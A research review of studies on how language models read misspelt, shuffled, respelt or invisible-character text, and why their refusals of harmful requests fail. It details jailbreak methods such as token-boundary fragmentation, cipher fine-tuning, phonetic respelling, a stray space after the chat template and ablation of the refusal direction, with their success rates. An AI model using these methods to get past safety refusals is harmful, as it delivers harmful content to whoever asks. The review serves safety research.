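Scrambling a word usually changes all its tokens, so there was little reason to expect a language model to read scrambled text well. Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could do so even when they scrambled all the letters of every word. They used sentences from 2023 news reports, which the models were unlikely to have memorized, and measured how much of the damage a model repaired:

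R = 1 − Σ ED(original, restored) / Σ ED(original, scrambled)

ED is the edit distance between two sentences, and the sums run over all sentences. A perfect repair gives R = 1, and a negative value means the model made the text worse. GPT-4 scored above 95%. Without worked examples, every open model in the study had a negative score on fully scrambled text.

Cao and colleagues also asked models questions whose answers were in the scrambled passages. GPT-4 scored 87.8% on a scale where 0% is its accuracy when random letters replaced the passage's words and 100% is its accuracy with clean text. On maths problems, scrambling the questions but not the worked examples lowered GPT-4's accuracy only from 66.9% to 64.2%, while the older GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 52.8% to 29.9%.

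The first letter of a word helped the models most, followed by the last letter, as with human readers. To look for a cause, Cao and colleagues further trained Llama 2 13B, an open model, on scrambled text. It became much better at reading such text, and training on swaps that resembled ordinary typos also helped. GPT-4 may have learned to read scrambled text from misspellings in its training data, which outsiders could not inspect.

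### Typos, shuffled letters and invisible characters

GPT-4's advantage over open models did not last. Zhuo and colleagues, in their paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tested fourteen configurations of open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen3 family and Meta's Llama 3 family. Each model solved problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions in words. The researchers altered the problems but left the instructions clean, and applied one of three edits:

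- In the typo test, each selected word lost a letter, had another replaced, had two neighbours swapped and gained a random letter.
- In the shuffling test, all the letters of each selected word went into random order.
- In the invisible-character test, one to three hidden characters followed every visible one.

The first two tests altered between 30% and 100% of the words with at least three letters and left numerals unchanged. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved, for a selection of the models. "Reasoner" marks the version of DeepSeek that reasons at length before it answers.

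| Model | Clean | Typos, 30% of words | Typos, all words | Shuffled, all words | One invisible character | Three invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 74.8 | 16.0 | 90.4 | 88.5 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 69.0 | 11.9 | 82.6 | 82.2 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8 | 50.3 | 3.3 | 71.6 | 66.3 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 48.2 | 1.1 | 40.7 | 43.4 | 2.6 |
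| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6 | 62.5 | 6.9 | 35.8 | 10.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.0 | 17.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

DeepSeek-Reasoner lost only four percentage points of accuracy when every eligible word was an anagram, but it lost most of its accuracy when every such word had four typos. Unlike shuffling, which keeps all of a word's letters, typos remove some and add wrong ones. Each of the four errors on its own lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy by no more than 40 points, with missing letters causing the largest drop.

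Larger Qwen3 models generally did better than smaller ones. The gap between families is harder to interpret because DeepSeek and Qwen3 received instructions in Chinese and Llama in English. GSM8K has also been public since 2021, so a model might recognize a damaged problem from its training data. Cao and colleagues had used recent news to avoid this.

Invisible characters lowered accuracy more in longer text. When Zhuo and colleagues put an irrelevant story before each problem and added one invisible character per visible one throughout, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 43.4% to 5.2% with the longest story. The stories did not lower accuracy when up to 70% of the words were shuffled, but when all the words were shuffled, accuracy fell from 40.7% to about 1%. A model that scores well on short problems may therefore do poorly on long prompts.

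#### Why large models cope

All three edits cause fragmentation, so Zhuo and colleagues tested it separately. They left the text unedited but gave the models each character as a separate token. Qwen3-30B still solved 91.4% of the problems, against 94.1% with normal tokens, and Llama-3.1-70B solved 88.3%, against 93.6%. Cutting each word at a random point lowered both models' scores by less than one percentage point. The smallest Qwen3 model's score dropped much more with single-character tokens, from 58.9% to 24.0%.

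In large models, then, fragmentation alone explains little of the loss of understanding. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* describes how models develop this tolerance for fragmented text. As the open model OLMo 2 7B was pre-trained, its internal representations of the same text split into different tokens moved closer together in most layers, though they never became identical. The same happened with clean and misspelt versions.

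Models often write out a corrected problem before solving it. With one invisible character added per visible one, Qwen3-30B did so in 67.3% of its answers, though many of the corrections contained mistakes. It solved 93% of the problems it restored correctly and 33% of those it did not rewrite. Telling it to clean the text before solving the problem raised its overall accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%. With 30% of the words shuffled, telling it to rewrite the problem raised accuracy from 71.6% to 76.0%, while telling it not to rewrite the problem lowered accuracy only to 68.8%.

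The model therefore understands much of the altered text without rewriting it. When it does rewrite, it produces "the" as a single token instead of spelling out t, h and e, which Zhuo and colleagues take as a sign that it has already recognized the word internally. They propose a different explanation for how models read each type of edit. Some attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, concentrate on visible characters and may help the model ignore invisible ones. Shuffled letters stay close together, and RoPE, the models' method of encoding position, may let them treat nearby letters as a group. With typos, a model may have to guess from the undamaged words nearby.

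Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations are still hypotheses. RoPE also can't explain the differences between the models, since all three families use it. DeepSeek-Reasoner solved 90.4% of the fully shuffled problems, while Llama-3.1-70B solved only 35.8%.

### Word form and context

A model could recognize a scrambled word from its letters or guess it from the rest of the sentence. In *Word Form Matters*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. They chose words of at least ten letters that normally form a single token. They then varied the share of inner letters they scrambled and the share of other words in the sentence they replaced with underscores, each from none to all.

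At each layer they compared x_o, the model's vector for the original word, with x_s, its vector for the last token of the scrambled word:

score = (x_o · x_s) / (‖x_o‖ ‖x_s‖)

This is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. In the first layer, the two vectors were unrelated. By the last layer, their similarity was close to 1 for words with a quarter of their inner letters scrambled, but only about 0.5 for words with all their inner letters scrambled. Removing the other words made almost no difference, even for the most scrambled words. Certain attention heads concentrated on the pieces of the scrambled word, and more of them became active as the scrambling increased.

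The result makes sense for long words that keep all their letters, because few other words resemble them. Context may matter more when letters are missing or wrong, which Wang, Gu and colleagues did not test. Llama also processes text from left to right, so the words after a scrambled word could not have affected that word's vector. A high score shows that the model represents the two spellings similarly, which is weaker evidence of understanding than a correct answer.

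Context matters when two words differ only in the order of their inner letters. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, counted such words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts. They kept each word's first and last letters and put the rest in alphabetical order, so "form" and "from" both became "form". Of 1,094,782 distinct word forms, only 1,372 became identical to another, or about one in 800. Sorting all the letters raised the number to 13,904, about one in 79.

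That count ignores word frequency, giving "from" the same weight as the rarest name in the corpus, so it understates how often collisions occur in running text. Sperduti and Moreo found more than 2.5 million sentences with at least one colliding word. They removed that word from each sentence and used BERT, a language model from 2018, to pick the candidate that fitted best. It chose correctly 96.58% of the time, but only 39.1% of the time when the missing word was "spectre" and the alternative was "sceptre". The other words were all spelt correctly, which made the task easier than reading a fully scrambled sentence.

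Sperduti and Moreo also trained small versions of BERT from scratch on Wikipedia text with sorted letters. On a standard set of language tasks, the model trained on clean text averaged 0.712. The one trained with sorted inner letters averaged 0.675 at first and 0.709 after four times as much training. With all letters sorted, longer training did not raise the average above 0.694. The order of inner letters therefore carries little information that a model can't recover from context, at least in English. A filter that ignored this order but used the surrounding sentence would confuse few words.

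### Two thresholds

An edit can make text unreadable to a given model while people can still read it, or the reverse. Invisible characters leave a sentence unchanged for a human reader, but inserting one after each visible character brought Llama-3.1-70B down to 10.0%. DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved nine in ten problems with fully shuffled words, though few people would manage to read a paragraph of such text.

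This report counts an edit as character-level only if people can still read the text, but that condition doesn't limit what models can read. As models improve, a safety test that covers only human-readable edits may miss a growing range of text that models can answer.

The exact human threshold is uncertain. Zhuo and colleagues judge shuffled text almost unreadable to humans, but they tested no people. Rayner and Warrington tested people, but mostly with one swap per word and many words left intact. To compare human and model thresholds directly, researchers would have to give people and models the same altered passages and ask both the same questions.

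All these tests used harmless material, such as maths problems, news and encyclopedia text, so the models had no reason to refuse. The results can show which edits leave a model able to understand a request, but not whether it would refuse a harmful request in the same spelling.

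## Experiments inside open models: why refusal fails when understanding survives

A model that solves a maths problem in scrambled spelling has evidently understood the text, so poor reading can't explain why it would answer a harmful request in similar spelling. To find the cause, researchers mostly use open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers learned in training). With the weights, researchers can record the model's activations (the vectors each layer computes from the text), change them, and check whether a lost refusal returns.

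### Four explanations and what they predict

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt offered the best-known explanation, mismatched generalisation, and a second cause, competing objectives. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) restates both in terms of training data. Mismatched generalisation occurs because refusal training can cover only part of the enormous range of text used in pre-training. Outside that part, the model keeps its abilities but has not been trained to refuse. With competing objectives, training did cover the request, but the model puts being helpful ahead of avoiding harm, for instance because the request is framed as an educational question.

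Peláez-González and colleagues add a third cause, lack of robustness, which applies when refusal training included a kind of harmful request but too few examples of it. Competing objectives have little to do with misspelt requests, since a typo gives the model no new reason to help. That leaves mismatch if the refusal data contained no misspelt harmful requests, or lack of robustness if it contained too few.

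Fragmentation is a more specific explanation. A model may have learned to refuse partly in response to the tokens for certain words. Splitting such a word removes its usual token, although later layers may still reconstruct the word from its pieces.

Other researchers look for the weakness in refusal itself. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* argues that safety training takes a shortcut by changing mainly the first few tokens of an answer. Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace this to how models generate text. A model that predicts one token at a time tends to continue the answer it has begun, so once it starts refusing or complying, it usually keeps doing so. A related view is that refusal depends on a single internal signal.

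Finally, the edit may have no effect. Models usually choose each token at random from a probability distribution, so a model that nearly always refuses a request will occasionally answer it.

| Explanation | What experiments should find |
|---|---|
| Mismatched generalisation | Refusal data contain no altered text, and refusals weaken in any unfamiliar form that the model can read |
| Fragmentation | Edits to words that signal harm weaken refusals more than edits to other words, and edits that split no words have little effect |
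| Dependence on the first tokens or on one signal | A small internal change removes the refusal, and reversing it brings the refusal back |
| Random sampling | Clean requests succeed as often as altered ones when both get the same number of tries |

The first three explanations can all be true together. A gap in the training data could make a model depend on whole-word tokens, and that dependence would weaken refusals more if a single signal controlled them. Random sampling is the only explanation that would make the others unnecessary.

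### Teaching models an unfamiliar script

Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, tested mismatched generalisation with text that refusal training was very unlikely to have covered. They replaced every letter with another by a fixed rule. This is a cipher rather than a character-level edit, because people need the key to read it, but it let the researchers watch models learn to read a script after their refusal training had ended.

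OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini could not read the script at first. It solved none of the transformed maths problems and gave no harmful answers to 100 transformed harmful requests. After training on transformed text, it solved 88.0% of the problems and gave harmful answers to 74.3% of the requests. It also gave harmful answers to 13.3% of the same requests in ordinary spelling, up from zero before this training. After similar training, Llama 3 8B, an open model, gave harmful answers to 3.7% of ordinary requests and 67.7% of transformed ones, while its maths score was about the same in both scripts.

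These runs are a flawed test of generalisation because the training data included some harmful examples in the new script, which could have taught the models to comply. Li, Sovrano and colleagues report that the gap can also appear after training on harmless examples alone, and that it often grows as they add harmful ones. Their cleaner evidence comes from two commercial models that were given examples of the script in the prompt and no extra training. The share of harmful answers from Google's Gemini 3 Flash rose from 2.3% to 43.0%, although its scores on three ability tests fell by at most 7.3 percentage points. For Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, the share rose from 0% to 12.0%.

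The results favour mismatched generalisation, since the models' abilities carried over to the new script better than their refusals did. Refusals still carried over to a considerable degree, especially in Claude. But the experiment can't separate mismatch from fragmentation, because a cipher also changes the tokens of almost every word.

Unfamiliarity alone does not predict which forms of text weaken refusals. *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao et al., 2026) reports that where stylistic patterns in harmful requests raised the attack success rate, they overlapped more with the model's instruction-tuning data (the examples that taught it to follow instructions). Fine-tuning a model on a particular style also made it more vulnerable to harmful requests in that style.

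A simple version of mismatched generalisation predicts the opposite, that a familiar style should be safer than an unfamiliar one. The finding fits a narrower version, in which the risk comes from forms that are common in helpfulness training data but rare in refusal training data. Typos could be such a form if developers train on real users' questions but write their harmful examples in clean prose. But Xiao and colleagues tested style rather than typos, so their results support this only by analogy.

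### Split words and the start of a refusal

Li, Liu and Wu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, tested the fragmentation explanation directly on readable text. They propose that BPE splits the words that signal harm into pieces the model never saw in harmful requests during refusal training, so the model fails to start its answer with a refusal. They used five small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Qwen series and one each from Gemma, Llama and Mistral.

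For the second link, they scanned 30,000 examples from three public datasets used in safety and preference training and found no deliberately fragmented prompts. To check that the detector worked, they also ran it on prompts known to be fragmented, and it caught at least 99% of them when the fragmentation was as heavy as in attacks. If the 30,000 examples were a random sample, the statistical "rule of three" would put the true share of such prompts below 3/30,000, or one in 10,000, with 95% confidence.

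This supports mismatch over a shortage of examples as the explanation, at least for heavily altered text. The scan is less informative about light edits, because it did not count prompts with a stray typo, and the data could contain some. Developers of commercial models keep much of their training data private, so outsiders can't tell whether it has the same gap.

The researchers then took HarmBench requests that each model had refused and altered them with an optimization aimed at fragmenting the safety-related words. The altered requests flipped the first token of the answer away from a refusal in 80–100% of cases. Overall, 48% of those flips led to harmful output, ranging from 29% to 65% across models. Multiplying the overall figures gives harmful answers for very roughly 40–50% of the originally refused requests. Three judges agreed on the ranking of the results, but the absolute rates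 could shift by 18 percentage points either way.

These high rates come from edits that a program selected for their effect, and ordinary typos would presumably do far less. The gap between flips and harmful answers is more informative about the cause. If the first token determined the rest of the response, nearly every flip should have produced a harmful answer, but about half did not. In those cases, the models may have refused a few words later, misunderstood the request or given a harmless reply. The first token therefore matters a great deal, as *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* would predict, but the tendency that Lyu and colleagues describe does not always hold.

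Li, Liu and Wu also altered chosen words and found that the disruption came from the safety-related ones. This favours fragmentation over the idea that any odd-looking text confuses the model, because edits to other words should then have worked as well. The result does not show whether the disruption comes from splitting a word or misspelling it, since a character-level edit usually does both.

### Finding the layer where the signal disappears

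To find where in the network the disruption takes effect, Li, Liu and Wu used activation patching, a standard method for testing what a part of a model does. A researcher runs the model on a clean request, which it refuses, and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on the altered request, which it answers, but replaces the activations in one layer with the saved ones. If the refusal returns, the replaced activations carried something that the edit had disrupted. One way to measure the effect of patching layer l is

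recovery(l) = P(refusal | altered request, layer l patched) − P(refusal | altered request)

where P is the probability that the model refuses. A value near zero means the patch made no difference. Repeating the procedure for each layer shows where the saved activations matter most.

The method placed the disrupted signal in roughly the last 30% of the layers, which is the last nine or ten in a 32-layer model such as Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the network has therefore processed the request before the failure appears. This is consistent with the model recovering the meaning of a split word in its earlier layers but failing to turn it into a refusal. It is evidence against one version of the fragmentation explanation, in which the harmful meaning is lost as soon as the tokenizer splits the word.

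Patches near the end of a network can restore a refusal even if the original disruption happened earlier, so their success doesn't show where the disruption began. The model computes its next token from the last layer's activations at the final position, so replacing all of them with those from the clean prompt would automatically reproduce the first token of the clean answer.

*Shaping the Safety Boundaries* reached a different conclusion about depth after examining seven other jailbreak methods. It found that low and middle layers were critical in moving harmful requests into a region where models are less sensitive to harm, while deeper layers mattered less. It attributes inconsistencies between earlier studies to samples that were too small. The two findings about depth can both be right, since activations may start to shift in early layers while the effect on refusal appears only in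 late ones. Most jailbreaks also change much more than spelling, so they may work differently inside the network.

### Respelling by sound

Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, studied text-message spellings such as "dezain" for "design". They took 460 harmful requests in 23 categories, phrased them as hypothetical scenarios, and made three versions of each. The first was in English, the second mixed in Hindi words written in Latin letters, and the third also respelt sensitive words by sound. Four models answered each version at six settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of tokens is.

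A judge model marked each answer as harmful or not, and as relevant or irrelevant to the request. The table gives average percentages for requests without role-play instructions. The last column excludes refusals.

| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, Hindi mixed in | Harmful, mixed and respelt | Relevant, mixed and respelt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.4 | 24.8 | 49.7 | 98.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.9 | 34.3 | 62.8 | 94.6 |
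| Gemma 1.1 7B | 24.5 | 65.0 | 54.7 | 65.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.6 | 74.1 | 68.0 | 74.5 |

GPT-4o-mini and Llama gave more harmful answers at each step and nearly always stayed on topic, so they had understood the respelt requests. In Gemma, respelling lowered both the harmful rate and the relevance of the answers, which suggests it had trouble reading the text. Mistral had already answered two thirds of the English requests harmfully, so there were few refusals for respelling to weaken. Respelling weakened refusals in the two models that refused most of the English requests and could still read the altered text. These are older models, and their attack success rates are weak evidence about current ones.

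Hindi is a serious confound because Aswal and Jaiswal did not test respelt English without it. For Llama, the two steps contributed almost equally, at 28.5 and 28.4 points. The second step also did more than respell words. In one published set of prompts, it replaced the ordinary words "specific", "use" and "purpose" with Hindi ones, and it translated one of the words that signalled harm instead of respelling it. The table therefore shows the effect of informal mixed-language text, with respelling as one part of it.

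#### Which tokens count towards a refusal

To see what had changed inside Llama, the researchers used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each part of the input contributes to a given output. For input component i it computes

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + a(x − x′))/∂xᵢ da

Here x is the actual input, x′ is a neutral baseline, and F is the model's score for the output being studied, in this case a refusal. The integral adds up the effect of component i as the input moves from x′ to x. A high attribution score means the token pushes the model towards refusing.

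In the English request that Aswal and Jaiswal show, the words that signalled harm had high scores in the early layers, and some kept them until layer 16. Those that kept their English spelling in the Hindi-mixed version behaved similarly. Their scores fell once respelling or translation had split them into pieces, as the fragmentation explanation predicts. However, they analysed only a small set of requests, chosen because the respelt version succeeded much more often than the mixed one. The scores illustrate a possible cause in those cases but can't show how often it operates.

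#### A probe that stops working halfway

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. Aswal and Jaiswal trained one for each layer of Llama to distinguish harmful English requests from harmless ones, then tested the probes, without retraining, on mixed and respelt versions of both. On English text, the probes were about 99% accurate in every layer. On the altered text, accuracy began at about 50%, no better than guessing, rose to about 99% in layers 7 to 17, and fell back to about 50% in layers 24 to 32.

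In the network's middle layers, harmful requests in altered spelling differed from harmless ones in much the same way as in English. This similarity disappeared in the later layers. These are nearly the same layers as the last 30% in the patching experiments, although the two teams used different methods and kinds of altered text. Together, the studies make it less likely that the tokenizer destroys the evidence of harm at the start.

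Neither half of the probe result is conclusive. The harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, so the probes may have learned to recognize topics or styles instead of harm. Their near-perfect accuracy in even the earliest layers suggests that simple differences in vocabulary were enough to separate the two sets. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is gone, either, since later layers could store it in a form that the English probe can't read. *Latent Undertow*, by David, Fomin and LeVi, found that ordinary typos shifted activations while leaving models' responses essentially unchanged.

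#### Training the later layers

Aswal and Jaiswal therefore intervened in the model. They froze Llama's layers up to 17 and trained the rest with two objectives, separately and together. The alignment objective made the activations for altered text resemble those for English:

L_align = average over trained layers of (1 − cos(h_English, h_altered))

The distillation objective made the model's next-token probabilities for altered text match its own probabilities for the English version. It used no examples labelled as refusals, so any new refusals had to come from the model's existing behaviour in English. The researchers then tested the model on 521 harmful requests that a program had converted into mixed and respelt text.

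| Training | Harmful answers | Relevant answers among non-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 94% |
| Alignment only | 40% | 42% |
| Distillation only | 19% | 86% |
| Both | 22% | 91% |

With alignment only, the English probes worked again on the altered text, but the model refused little more than before and often strayed off topic. Activations that a probe classifies correctly are evidently not enough for a refusal. With distillation only, the harmful rate more than halved, and the probes also recovered, although the objective did not require this.

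The distillation result favours mismatched generalisation. The tokenizer stayed the same, so sensitive words were still split into pieces, yet the model learned to refuse many of the requests. If it learned to single out harmful ones, the frozen layers must already have passed on enough information to recognize them. But the measurements don't rule out that the model learned to refuse altered text in general, because the relevance figure excludes refusals and covers only harmful requests. The concern is realistic because Li, Liu and Wu reduced harmful answers in some of their own training trials only by making the model refuse harmless prompts as well.

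A side result supports this. When Aswal and Jaiswal put well-known role-play instructions in front of the altered requests, Llama's harmful rate fell from 63% to between 0% and 21%, depending on the instructions. Llama's developers had trained it to resist adversarial prompts, and it seems to have recognized these instructions as a sign of an attack. Adding them brought back most of the refusals, even though the words were still split.

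#### The role of chance

Random sampling explains little of the increase in this study. Each version of a request got the same six tries, and the researchers averaged the results instead of counting the best one. Harmful rates were nearly the same at every temperature, including zero, where a model always picks its most probable token. Success varied far more between requests (average standard deviation 0.370) than between temperatures (0.136). These results don't rule out a larger role for chance in studies that try many random edits and keep any that work, because both the edit and the answer are then subject to chance.

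### Token counts and unusual cuts

The increase in the number of tokens measures fragmentation, but it can't fully explain why refusals fail. Tokenizers also split rare words that are spelt correctly, such as "Ostriches" in an earlier example. If splitting a word were enough to disable a refusal, models would routinely fail to refuse unedited harmful requests whose key terms are long or technical. Those terms appear in their usual pieces during refusal training, so the model can learn to respond to them, but an edit produces an unfamiliar set of pieces.

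Some edits change a word's tokens without adding any. Llama 3.2's tokenizer splits both the correct and the misspelt form of the Turkish word "saatteki" into three tokens, but two of the three are different. Respelling "bread" as "bred" may replace one whole-word token with another. Such edits should leave refusals intact if the number of tokens is what matters, but could still weaken them if refusal depends on familiar tokens, because the usual ones are gone. The experiments so far don't show which explanation is right, since neither Li, Liu and Wu nor Aswal and Jaiswal report separate results for edits that keep the token count the same.

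Geh and colleagues provide the best evidence that the division into tokens itself matters. They found that a harmful request can escape refusal when only this division changes and the text stays the same, which rules out misspelling as the cause. An unusual division doesn't have to produce more tokens either, since both of their ways of dividing "penguin" give two.

When Zhuo and colleagues split text into single characters, large models solved only slightly fewer maths problems, but the experiments on refusals suggest that unusual splits can weaken safety much more. Mismatched generalisation predicts this difference. Many character-level edits create the mismatch by changing the letters only slightly while fragmenting the text into unfamiliar sequences of tokens.

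### Refusal as a single point of failure

Gaps in the training data would matter less if refusal had several independent triggers. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that in practice it often depends on one. Their starting point is the refusal direction, which earlier researchers had found by comparing a model's average activations on two sets of prompts:

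r = mean(h | harmful prompts that it refuses) − mean(h | harmless prompts)

Here h is the activation vector at a given layer and token position. Adding r to the activations for a harmless prompt tends to make the model refuse it. To remove the direction from a harmful prompt's activations, researchers subtract the part of h that lies along r:

h′ = h − ((h · r) / ‖r‖²) r

Coalson and Hong removed this direction in four models and tested them on 200 harmful prompts. The attack success rate rose sharply in all four. Removing one direction was enough to disable refusal, even though other studies had found that models represent refusal in several directions. Coalson and Hong call such a system fail-open because a partial failure leads to a harmful answer, whereas a fail-closed system would still refuse.

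Prompts can have an effect similar to editing a chatbot's activations, which users can't do directly. Six kinds of attack reduced the activations' similarity to the refusal direction, by as much as 83%. The attacks ranged from program-optimized strings to human-written prompts, so very different changes to a request can weaken the same signal.

The training method in the same paper tests whether a backup way of refusing would help. It finds a direction whose removal disables refusal, removes it, and trains the model to refuse without it. The next round finds another such direction and removes both, so the model has to learn a third way to refuse. A second objective keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the originals. After several rounds, the average success rate across the six attacks was 1.6%, a reduction of 90–97% depending on the model. The trained models complied with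 88.5% of harmless prompts on average.

This supports the idea that narrow refusal is a cause of failure, because adding independent routes to refusal made the attacks much less successful. It is weaker evidence about spelling edits, because the six attacks did not include ordinary typos or lookalike letters, and Coalson and Hong did not measure how such edits affect the refusal direction. A mismatch in the training data could also explain why the refusal signal is weak, and reliance on a single direction could explain why that weakness does so much damage.

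### Recognizing harm and acting on it

A model may fail to refuse because it no longer recognizes a request as harmful, or because it recognizes the harm but does not act on it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that models have a harmfulness direction in their activations that is distinct from the refusal direction. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction made models interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without reversing the model's judgment of whether the instruction was harmful.

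In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) likewise propose that safety depends on two separate sets of internal features, one for recognition and one for execution. If they are right, an edit could leave recognition intact and affect only the later execution step. That would fit the late position of the disrupted signal in the experiments by Li, Liu and Wu, and explain how a model can understand a harmful request and still answer it.

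Other work suggests that attacks interfere with recognition too. Ball and colleagues (2026) extracted a vector from activations under one class of attack and used it to make unrelated classes less effective. They infer that different attacks may share a mechanism, possibly the suppression of harmfulness features. *JailbreakScope* examined five models under seven strategies and found that attacks strengthened the components that promote agreement and weakened those that produce refusals. As a result, the activations for harmful requests moved towards those for safe ones.

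Both processes could operate in misspelt requests. The falling attribution scores in the phonetic study suggest that the altered words contribute less to a refusal, which would happen if the model failed to detect the harm. The success of the English probes in the middle layers suggests that the model does detect the harm but loses the connection to refusal later. But a probe that separates harmful from harmless prompts could be picking up either harmfulness or refusal, because in English the model usually refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones. Testing probes on misspelt harmful requests that the model answers, and on harmless requests that it wrongly refuses, would separate the two signals, because harmfulness and refusal don't coincide in either case.

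## Refusal tests with a single altered prompt

Li, Liu and Wu measured high success rates with edits that a program had selected for their effect. People who misspell a request usually write only one version, without knowing which version a model is likely to answer. To test such edits, researchers alter each harmful request once, send it to the model and compare the answer with the model's answer to the unaltered request.

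Suppose that, out of N requests, the model refuses a of them only in their clean form and b of them only in their altered form. The attack success rate then changes by

ΔASR = (a − b) / N

A result near zero can mean that the edit had no effect, or that it produced new refusals about as often as it removed old ones. In *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) added typos and paraphrases to harmful requests for several open models and found changes in both directions, including unsafe answers that became refusals.

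### Misspelt requests

*SORRY-Bench* (2024) is a benchmark of 440 harmful requests in 44 categories, with 20 reworded versions of each, one of them misspelt. A fine-tuned Mistral 7B judged whether each answer fulfilled the request. The table gives the percentage of requests fulfilled by each of eight models, all from 2024 or earlier.

| Model | Clean | Misspelt | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
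| GPT-4o | 30 | 35 | +5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22 | 30 | +8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 | 36 | +1 |
| Gemma 7B | 18 | 30 | +12 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35 | 33 | −2 |
| Mistral 7B | 67 | 69 | +2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68 | 69 | +1 |

The average increase is about three points. If the two sets of 440 answers were independent samples, chance could produce a difference of about six points, so only Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B show a clear effect. Mistral 7B and OpenChat refused only a third of the clean requests.

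Other ways of rewording the requests had much larger effects than misspelling. Technical vocabulary raised the rate by 8 to 19 points, and adding a logical argument for complying raised it by 11 to 67. Putting the requests into a Caesar cipher lowered the rate for every model except GPT-4o, mostly because the models couldn't read them, whereas they could still read the misspelled requests.

### Tests on newer models

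Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 81 harmful requests from four public collections. Most of their study concerns ways of reframing a request, but one of its conditions replaced letters with digits and symbols (leetspeak). Claude Sonnet 4 also acted as the judge and placed each answer on a four-level scale, from 0 for a full refusal to 3 for full compliance. The weighted score is

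WASR = (1/n) × Σ levelᵢ / 3

where n is the number of answers. Every model scored lower on leetspeak than on clean text.

| Model | Clean | Leetspeak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.4% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.4% | 14.8% |

GPT-5's drop is a total of two steps on the scale across all 81 answers, which could easily be chance, while Gemini's is sixteen. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju argue that disguised text makes models suspicious, and they quote Claude pointing out an attempt to split up a request. But that was a different kind of disguise, and a model might also score lower on leetspeak because it misread some requests. Leetspeak is one of the most conspicuous edits, so the result may not hold for an ordinary typo or a hidden character.

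Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (October 2026) tested more recent models in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*. They produced 1,836 altered versions of 97 SORRY-Bench requests about self-harm, violence and discrimination, and sent them to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which had each refused more than 95% of the clean requests. Automated judges flagged 312 apparent changes from refusal to compliance, but human reviewers confirmed only 19 of them.

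The 19 confirmed cases are about 0.5% of the 3,672 answers to altered requests. The true share could be somewhat higher, because people checked only the cases that the judges had flagged. The rate also covers more than spelling edits, since one of the study's seven kinds of alteration changes which group of people a request mentions. Five of the seven produced confirmed cases, but Moshood and colleagues did not rank them because there were so few cases.

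### One character after the end of the prompt

Before a chat model receives a user's message, software places the message inside a chat template, a fixed frame that often includes general instructions, followed by labels for the user's turn and the assistant's answer. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025) report that a stray space at the end of this template often made the open model Vicuna 7B answer harmful requests, which they discovered through an error in another experiment.

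They then tested fourteen open models on 100 requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful instructions. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. The success rate rose by at least 37 percentage points in nine of the models. The table shows a selection of the results, in percent.

| Model | Nothing added | One space added |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3 | 100 |
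| Llama 7B | 1 | 92 |
| ChatGLM 6B | 8 | 62 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0 | 37 |
| MPT 7B | 15 | 21 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 0 |

A space did not raise the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-3.5 Turbo. Lin and colleagues also tried other single characters, and the most effective raised Claude's rate from 0% to 33% and GPT-3.5's from 19% to 58%.

These effects are among the largest reported for small edits, but they have little to do with the user's spelling. The added character comes after the assistant's label, just before the model's answer, so the request keeps its normal spelling and tokens. Chat users can't put a character there, because everything they type goes before that label. Someone who runs an open model can, and so can a developer whose provider lets customers write the start of an answer. Lin and colleagues describe their test as a way to probe models rather than a practical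 attack.

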